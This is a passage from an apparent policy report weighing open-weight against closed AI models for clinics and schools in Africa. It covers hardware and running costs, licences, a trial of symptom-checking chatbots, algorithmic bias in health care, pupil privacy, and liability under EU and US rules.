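In Africa, 37% of people use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide, according to 2024 International Telecommunication Union figures cited by Okolo and Raji. These figures are for individuals, so a clinic may have a connection even where most of its patients don't. But a cloud service is a poor choice wherever the connection often fails.

A model that runs locally works without the internet but still needs electricity. Malawi's tablet programme has to supply solar power to its schools, and teachers in the Sierra Leone trial complained about power cuts as well as the internet. A small computer that draws 150 watts for ten hours uses 1.5 kilowatt-hours a day. Generating that from five hours of strong sun takes at least 300 watts of solar panels, plus a battery for cloudy days. Phones need far less power, but most of the health workers' phones in the Ugandan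 trial had too little memory to run the model.

Access to chips is another barrier. Okolo and Raji report that almost half of the world's data centres are in the United States and that training a leading model may cost $1 billion by 2027. But few clinics or ministries need to train one from scratch. Training Apertus took three months on more than 4,000 chips, according to swiss.tech, or about 8.6 million chip-hours if they ran without a break. Fine-tuning its largest version on medical questions took 64 chips about three hours, or 192 chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the original training would cost about $17 million and the medical fine-tuning about $400.

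Many universities can therefore afford at least the computing for fine-tuning, but running the model every day afterwards is harder to pay for. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) points out that funders sometimes pay for training but seldom for inference (running a finished model to answer questions). Many people can therefore use an open-weight model only through a company's paid service, even though the weights are free.

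### Staff, licences and upkeep

Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top AI researchers move abroad. Losing them makes it harder for a country to build its own models, but a clinic network needs less specialised staff, who can install updates, notice when answers get worse and fix a server. Governments can train such people fairly quickly, though trained staff may still leave for better pay. Kenya plans to expand its open-source training from 70 civil servants to over 200, according to the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which Kenya joined in November 2026. The course covers software development, security and governance.

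Licences can block reuse even when the files are free. Jacaranda's licence for UlizaLlama forbids commercial use, so a Kenyan company would need permission to charge clinics for hosting the model. Some developers use "responsible AI" licences, which ban harmful uses. The Alliance's expert group advised against accepting these because they are hard to enforce and conflict with the usual definition of open source. Often the licence covers only the model's weights. *If open source is to win, it must go public* notes that the instructions, software connections and later training that turn a model into a useful tool may remain private.

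The best figures on what happens after launch come from ordinary software. In November 2026, the Alliance reported 244 government deployments of 18 of its recognised software products in 103 countries, about three-quarters of them in low- and lower-middle-income countries. This is good evidence that open software can reach poorer countries in large numbers, though the Alliance acknowledges that its count doesn't measure benefit.

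Nearly 40% of the deployments were still pilots or partly installed. For MOSIP, an identity system, 16 of 22 were pilots. Some of these may be new, but pilots often run on grants, and the Alliance's 2025 report describes sharp cuts in development aid that year. When a grant ends, a ministry has to pay for hosting, repairs and staff from its own budget.

An AI system costs more to maintain than most software because someone has to keep checking its answers and updating its guidelines. A small team that wants to keep the Alliance's label also has to go through reassessment every year.

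### When does a local computer pay for itself?

GPT-4o cost Penda about $0.04 per patient. Suppose a clinic could instead buy a $4,000 computer and run a free open-weight model on it. The computer pays for itself after

$4,000 / $0.04 = 100,000 consultations

Penda's clinics average about 25,000 visits a year each, so a clinic would take four years to reach 100,000 visits. A clinic with 10,000 visits a year would take ten years, and its computer would probably break before then.

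The sum leaves out everything except the purchase. Assume that the computer lasts five years, which spreads its price over $800 a year. Electricity might cost $90 a year, repairs $400 and a technician's monthly visit $360. The total is $1,650 a year, however many patients come:

| Visits per year | Closed service at $0.04 | Local computer |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $400 | $1,650 |
| 25,000 | $1,000 | $1,650 |
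| 41,250 | $1,650 | $1,650 |
| 100,000 | $4,000 | $1,650 |

On these assumptions, a local computer is cheaper only for a clinic with more than about 41,000 visits a year, well above Penda's average. The threshold depends heavily on the price of the closed service, and would be 375,000 questions a year at the $0.0044 per answer that the Rwandan researchers paid. The comparison also assumes, in the local computer's favour, that a model small enough to run on it would be as good and as fast as GPT-4o.

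The result changes if the clinic has no internet connection. If a clinic with 25,000 visits had to pay $50 a month for a satellite link just to use the closed service, it would spend $1,600 a year, almost the same as for the local computer. Clinics that can't get a link at a reasonable price, or whose patients' notes may not leave the clinic, can only choose between a local model and no AI.

Clinics can lower the cost of running an open model by sharing a server. A ministry whose 200 clinics handle 2 million visits a year would pay $80,000 annually for the closed service. In many countries that could cover an engineer and some rented chips, so a shared open model might compete on price. But the clinics would need an internet connection to use it, so it wouldn't help the most remote ones.

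### Public computing and Apertus

Switzerland has gone further than most countries in building a public alternative. According to Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now*, the country's national supercomputing centre has nearly 11,000 advanced NVIDIA chips, and the Swiss AI Initiative, a group of universities and research institutes, received ten million chip-hours a year. Training the Apertus model would have used most of one year's allocation. USI's *Apertus* (2025) reports that the Swiss government funded the project.

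This money has produced a working model that anyone can download. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the team trained the first version, released in September 2025, on text in more than 1,000 languages, 40% of it non-English. The telecoms company Swisscom was among the first to offer it to customers. The team has since released a second version, which EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* describes as a step towards an open alternative to commercial AI. MeditronFO shows that other researchers can build on the model.

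Apertus is still weaker than the best open-weight models, at least on the MeditronFO team's medical tests. A model may also list 1,000 languages without writing well in all of them, and medical tests have found large gaps in African languages even among leading models.

Running Apertus for the public took help from companies. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* thanks a group of computing partners led by Amazon Web Services, alongside public centres in Switzerland and Australia. This dependence is milder than relying on a closed model, because another host could run the same weights if Amazon withdrew, although somebody would still have to pay that host.

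Poorer countries have made much less progress so far. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend a strategy for giving public-interest projects access to computing, and Gimpel and Mirón Torres suggest that development banks, donors and governments should share the cost. Neither proposal comes with computing time. The Alliance favours small models for specific tasks, which would need less computing.

### Current AI and local-language data

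Current AI, a foundation launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025, is "mobilizing" $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative to commercial AI, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*. That figure doesn't show how much has been spent. The foundation has started a 12-month project to build an easy-to-use product entirely from open parts. The first result is Alpha Chat, a prototype chatbot that runs on Apertus and took seven weeks to build.

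Seven weeks is very quick, which suggests that a good open base model saves later developers time. But a prototype is still far from a service with support staff, reliable servers and users in the places that lack alternatives. A better measure of the foundation's success would be how many clinics or schools still use its products after their first grants end.

Efforts to collect data in neglected languages are at an earlier stage. The Digital Public Goods Alliance and its partners have produced a free toolkit for collecting, cleaning and checking open training data. The Alliance's *Open data 4 public interest AI updates* presents the toolkit partly as a way to fill language gaps. In October 2026, the Alliance and its partners launched a collection of recognised digital public goods for AI developers, including language datasets, safety tools and a platform for comparing models. The collection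 should save a team in Malawi some searching, but the team still has to pay people to record, translate and check examples in Chichewa.

Publishing such data can also be expensive. The Alliance warns that AI companies' automated programs copy open websites so heavily that hosting bills have risen sharply for projects that often rely on volunteers. A wealthy company could also train a closed model on a free collection of texts that a community spent years building, and give nothing back, though speakers of the language might still benefit if the model served them well. The Alliance has published a guide to possible defences, from limits on automated visitors to new licences, and concludes that technical measures alone won't solve the problem.

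### Would a subsidised closed service be quicker?

A donor could reasonably pay for a closed service instead. The best trials in clinics and schools mostly used closed models, which were ready at the time and didn't require users to run their own servers. At Penda's price, the estimated $17 million for training Apertus would pay for AI advice in about 430 million consultations. Even in Switzerland, where a public model was available, large banks such as UBS were already using OpenAI's and Microsoft's products, according to The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model*.

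The figure of 430 million slightly undervalues Apertus, because any number of people can use the model for any purpose once it exists, while a subsidised consultation helps one patient. But it shows how much care a donor could buy now. Free access to a model also wouldn't solve every problem, since many pupils with a free tutor hardly used it.

The main reply is that the supplier can change the terms. A price rise from $0.04 to $0.40 per patient would increase Penda's yearly bill from $16,000 to $160,000. Suppliers can also disrupt a project by replacing the model, as Google did with the Gemini model partway through the Sierra Leone trial. Okolo and Raji argue that countries that can't build AI end up relying on systems designed for other places.

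A tenfold price rise is possible but unlikely while several companies compete and anyone can host a nearly equivalent open-weight model. Penda's team also thinks it could replace GPT-4o with another model without much trouble. A clinic can therefore benefit from open models without running one, because they limit what a closed supplier can charge. This protection is weaker where only one supplier's model handles the local language well.

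Users of open-weight models depend on the developers too. Jacaranda has built on models from Meta and Google, and neither company has to release a successor. Jacaranda could keep using its existing weights, but they would gradually fall behind newer models.

Most connected clinics and schools would probably do best to use whichever service works best now and prepare to leave it. That means keeping their own copies of the instructions, local test cases and corrected answers, and asking for several months' notice of any change to the model or its price. They could also run the same test cases on the best open-weight model once a year. A donor paying the subsidy could make these steps a condition of the grant, at little extra cost.

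## What harm can these systems do to patients and pupils, and who is responsible?

A clinic or school can harm people even when it uses the best available model. Users may misunderstand an accurate model, or the model may accurately predict the wrong thing. In either case, the developer, the company that adapted the model, and the clinic or school can each blame the others.

### People did worse with chatbots than the chatbots did alone

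Many people now ask a chatbot about their symptoms with no clinician present. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each person played the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had supplied the relevant conditions.

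The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o (a closed model), Llama 3 or Command R+ (both open-weight), or whatever they would normally use at home. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers.

| Share of cases (%) | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| A relevant condition came up in the conversation | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
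| The person then listed a relevant condition | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| The person chose the right action | under 44.2 | under 44.2 | under 44.2 |

The odds of naming conditions correctly were 1.76 times as high for people without a chatbot as for those with one (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If chatbot users were right in a third of cases, the comparison group was right in about 47%. The groups did about equally well on the more important question of what to do, with roughly 43% of answers right, and all tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

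In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the person began by giving only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and left the user to choose. Of the conditions people finally listed, 39% were correct, hardly better than a random pick from the suggestions. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, and the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other, correctly, to seek emergency care.

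The chatbots in the trial were no better than people's usual sources for deciding where to go for care, and worse for working out what might be wrong. This is a narrower claim than Payne's warning, when the University of Oxford (2026) announced the results, that asking a language model about symptoms "can be dangerous". The participants weren't ill or frightened, and most of those without a chatbot used a search engine or what they already knew. Someone whose only alternative is a neighbour's advice might benefit from the same chatbot.

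All three models are now several generations old, and newer ones have more medical knowledge, but a lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right. Conversations with patients simulated by another language model didn't predict people's results well either. The models seem to have lacked the skill of asking patients for information they hadn't given, and MedGemma 1.5 4B, a much newer open-weight model, is still bad at this.

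A health ministry could repeat the test with its own chatbot before launch. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total.

### How an accurate score can hide illness

A system can also widen inequality without making any errors on the task its developers set. The best-known case predates chatbots. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost. That seemed reasonable, because sick people usually cost more and insurers already have the figures. But

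cost = care needed × share of that care the patient receives

Suppose two patients are equally ill, and one has more trouble getting to a doctor:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Care needed | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Share received | 100% | 60% |
| Cost, and therefore the correct score | $10,000 | $6,000 |

If the programme accepts everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, it takes A and rejects B. Patient B would have to need more than $13,333 of care to qualify. Both predictions are exactly right, so an audit that compared predicted costs with actual costs would find nothing wrong.

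Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern in real records. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing that gap would have raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the target to a mix of cost and health, the bias fell by 84%.

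A ministry in a poor country could easily make the same mistake. If it judged a clinic's AI by how few patients came back, it would count a mother who couldn't afford a second visit as a success.

Language models can also be biased more directly, by recommending different care for the same case depending on the patient's background. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar et al., 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, changing only the description of the patient's background. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as rich than for the same patients described as having low or middle incomes. They recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as was medically justified. Both open and closed models had these biases.

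Anyone can run this kind of test, even on a closed model. But it would have missed the bias in the cost software, which didn't use race, so changing a patient's race would not have affected the score. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they had the scores together with patients' medical records and race. Access to such records can matter more to auditors than access to a model's weights.

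Privacy law can make those records hard to use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, lets more organisations use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias. Hospitals and schools that use high-risk systems may now do so, but only where such data are strictly necessary.

### What pupils reveal to a tutor

Pupils' conversations with an AI tutor show what they misunderstood, how hard they tried and when they gave up. They may also reveal much that is unrelated to the lesson. Most of the off-task messages to Khanmigo in Tennessee were probably harmless, but an unhappy pupil might write about a parent's illness or the family's immigration status.

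Schools and researchers have good reasons to keep some of what pupils type. Oreopoulos and Low learned how little pupils used Khanmigo by analysing what they typed, and a school may have to act if a child reports abuse. But stored records can leak. In December 2024, a hacker stole the details of tens of millions of pupils from PowerSchool, a company that runs school record systems. Pupils in Sierra Leone had some accidental protection because they shared devices, so researchers couldn't link a conversation to one pupil.

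In the EU and the US, the school generally decides what the company may do with pupils' records, so their contract should say how long the company keeps conversations, who can read them and whether the company may train models on them. A school that runs an open-weight model on its own computer avoids sharing conversations with a company, but teachers may be able to read all of them, and someone has to remember to delete them.

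Consent means little when a whole class has to use the tool. A parent can refuse only if the school offers the child another way to learn the same material. That requires a teacher and a room, and some schools in Sierra Leone had no room to spare. EU data protection law treats consent as doubtful when one side has far more power, so state schools usually rely on their legal duty to teach as the basis for using pupils' data. American regulators have long let schools consent on behalf of parents of children under 13, but only for educational uses.

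Neither approach justifies reusing the conversations to train a commercial model. A school can reasonably require pupils to do the lesson, but it should ask separately about any other use and make sure that refusing does not disadvantage the child.

### Risks particular to open releases

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it and may not know who has it or what they have changed. Users can also remove safeguards. Crane AI Labs left dosing advice out of EaseHealth, but another developer could start from the same Google model and add it.

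For pupils, the most obvious misuse is using image models to make fake nude pictures of classmates. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems made for this purpose, and systems that foreseeably produce such pictures and lack adequate safeguards. A developer's duties under the new law depend partly on how it released the system. A company that runs its own service may have to follow up reports of misuse, while an open-source developer has to take only the corrective steps that are reasonable for that kind of release. Developers have to guard against foreseeable ways around their safeguards that don't require significant technical changes, so a developer would probably not be responsible if someone removed the safeguards by retraining the model.

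When a clinic runs its own copy of a model, nobody outside the clinic can monitor how it behaves. The owner of a closed service can monitor its model, but only by keeping or inspecting conversations.

Outsiders can respond to these risks by examining and repairing an open release, as Luginbuhl and Yang and colleagues did with small versions of MedGemma. But the Asian Development Bank warns, in its foreword to Stinckwich and colleagues' study, that requiring full openness could make misuse easier.

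For medical and teaching models, neglect is probably a bigger danger than misuse. A criminal gains little from MedGemma that a general open-weight model wouldn't provide, but a clinic could easily keep using an old copy after treatment guidelines change. Planted falsehoods in training data are a separate risk. App makers could reduce the danger from neglect by keeping a list of clinics to warn about faults and by making the app stop giving advice when its guidelines are out of date.

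### Who answers for a missed emergency?

Suppose a nurse describes a pregnant woman's headache to an app built on MedGemma. The app calls it harmless, and the woman later has a seizure. The fault could lie in Google's model, in the app maker's fine-tuning, in the compression that made the model fit on a phone or in a blood-pressure reading that nobody took. A fair division of responsibility would follow what each party controls:

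| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (Google) | The original training and tests | Faults it knew about or should have found, and an honest description of the model |
| Adapter (the app maker) | Fine-tuning, instructions, compression | Whether the finished app is safe for its purpose |
| Clinic | Phones, updates, staff training | Whether staff have a current version and know its limits |
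| Nurse | The examination, the notes, the final decision | Checking what a nurse can reasonably check |

MedGemma's licence puts most of the responsibility on whoever adapts the model. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* require anyone who passes on the model or a modified version to include the same restrictions, mark the files they changed and seek approval from health regulators "when applicable". Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* bans dangerous or illegal uses. Google can update this policy, so the conditions for using the same weights may change.

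Developers who adapt a model are the right people to test the finished app, because only they know what it is for. But Google also gains from their work. It lists EaseHealth among MedGemma's "real-world clinical applications", while its guide for developers says the model "isn't yet clinical-grade" for interpreting medical images. A start-up like Crane also has far less money than Google, so an injured patient who won a claim against it might still receive very little.

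### The AI Act's dates and its open-source exemption

The AI Act imposes its strictest duties on high-risk systems. In education, these include systems that decide admissions, mark pupils' work or monitor exams for cheating. A tutor that assesses pupils to decide what they learn next is probably high-risk too, but one that only explains fractions may not be. In medicine, a system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessor's approval. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, says this covers the vast majority of AI medical devices, though it may not cover a few low-risk ones that manufacturers certify themselves.

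The July amendment postponed these duties because the technical standards weren't ready:

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| New education systems | 2 December 2027 |
| New medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Those older systems, if meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

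The regulation puts the 2030 deadline in its rule on older systems, although the law firm Cooley describes it as the deadline for all high-risk systems meant for public authorities. If the deadline covers only older systems, a state school that adopts an automatic marking system just before December 2027 could use it for 32 months before the duties apply. Chatbots launched since 2 August 2026 already have to tell people that they are talking to AI.

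The AI Act exempts systems released under a free and open-source licence unless they are high-risk, fall under a ban or have to meet the disclosure rules for chatbots and generated content. Developers of open general-purpose models are also excused from some of the paperwork, unless the model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". They still have to summarise their training data and have a copyright policy.

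A developer that publishes a general model can have fairly light duties, but a company that turns the model into a diagnostic device takes on the full set. A school may also become a system's legal "provider", with duties meant for a software company, if its teachers set up a general open-weight model to mark exams. Schools would be wise to get legal advice first, but poorer schools are least able to afford it.

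The AI Act sets duties and fines but doesn't compensate patients. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a person injured by defective software sold from 9 December 2026 can claim compensation without proving negligence. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A volunteer who shares an open-source model would therefore not be liable under the directive, but a company that builds the model into a paid product could be liable for its defects.

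### American rules depend on the doctor's judgement

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains when advice software doesn't count as a device. It has to meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as notes, single test results or guidelines.
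3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and doesn't direct or replace their judgement.
4. It lets the professional check the reasons for the advice, so that they don't mainly rely on the software.

Software that gives only one recommendation fails the third condition, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth, because the professional wouldn't have time to check the recommendation. Software that advises patients counts as a device, although the FDA doesn't enforce its device rules for some low-risk products.

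If clinics in the US used the tools from earlier sections, the rules would probably apply like this:

| Tool | Who gets the advice | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Consult | A clinician, during a visit | Perhaps exempt, if clinicians can check its reasons |
| EaseHealth, warning of eclampsia during a delivery | A midwife | Device, because the decision is urgent |
| PROMPTS, answering a question about symptoms | A patient | Device |

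The fourth condition also gives a small advantage to fully open models. The FDA recommends describing the data behind the software so that clinicians can judge whether it suits their patients. An app maker that uses a closed model can describe its own tests, but may know little about the model's training.

The exemption assumes that professionals can tell good advice from bad, which the health workers in Kano found hard. American doctors may do better, but exempting software from review because a doctor will check it also makes the doctor an obvious person to blame. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want tech companies to be responsible for the safety of these devices, arguing that the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools. That is mostly right, though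 a company cannot make up for an examination that a doctor skipped.

These groups were responding to the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026 that doesn't change any rules. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the discussion paper drew hundreds of comments. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the FDA is considering tests modelled on a doctor's training, starting with benchmarks and moving to more realistic settings. Requirements would be stricter for software that acts more independently or could do more damage.

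Under the FDA's discussion paper, the agency would test the finished product and not just the model inside it, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). This makes sense given the Oxford-led trial, in which the models did well alone but the people using them did not. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that a model's developer could give the FDA information about it confidentially, but the device maker would still have to prove that the product was safe. A company that builds a device on open weights would have the same responsibility, and might have no developer to ask for help.

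The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product's launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices approved, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before launch tests only one version on one group of patients, while monitoring catches problems that nobody predicted. This approach works for a hospital with an internet connection, but error reports from an offline app might arrive months late or not at all, so the app has to be tested better before launch.

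### Where regulators are weak

When it announced its discussion paper, the FDA (2026) suggested that the resulting approach could be "a potential model for regulators around the world". If a poorer country copied the lighter checks before launch but could not pay for the monitoring, its patients would have less protection than Americans have.

Foreign rules offer these patients little direct help. The AI Act covers systems sold in the EU or whose output people use there, so it doesn't protect a patient in Uganda, even if the model was made in Europe. MedGemma's licence requires approval from health regulators only "when applicable", so it adds no protection in a country that doesn't require approval. But if a company sells the same product in Europe, a Ugandan ministry could ask the company for the safety documents it prepared for European regulators.

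Some countries also have data protection authorities that can act. In 2023, Kenya's fined a school in Nairobi 4.55 million shillings for posting pictures of pupils without their parents' consent. Such an authority could deal with a company that misused pupils' conversations, but not with an AI tutor that taught them badly or a chatbot that missed pre-eclampsia.

Otherwise, protection mostly has to come from whoever pays for the system. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend that public AI projects set out who is responsible at each stage and how people can get redress. They also want countries to be able to evaluate and audit a system locally before adopting it, and funders to consider reported outcomes when they renew support. These are sensible conditions for a grant, but a funder that wants its project to succeed may be slow to publicise harm. An independent hospital or university would be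 better placed to investigate complaints.

Before allowing an app to reach patients, a health ministry could also require it to display a phone number for reporting mistakes to someone who can switch it off. The ministry could also require the supplier or donor to set aside money to compensate anyone the app injures, so that a woman in Luweero wouldn't have to sue a company in California.
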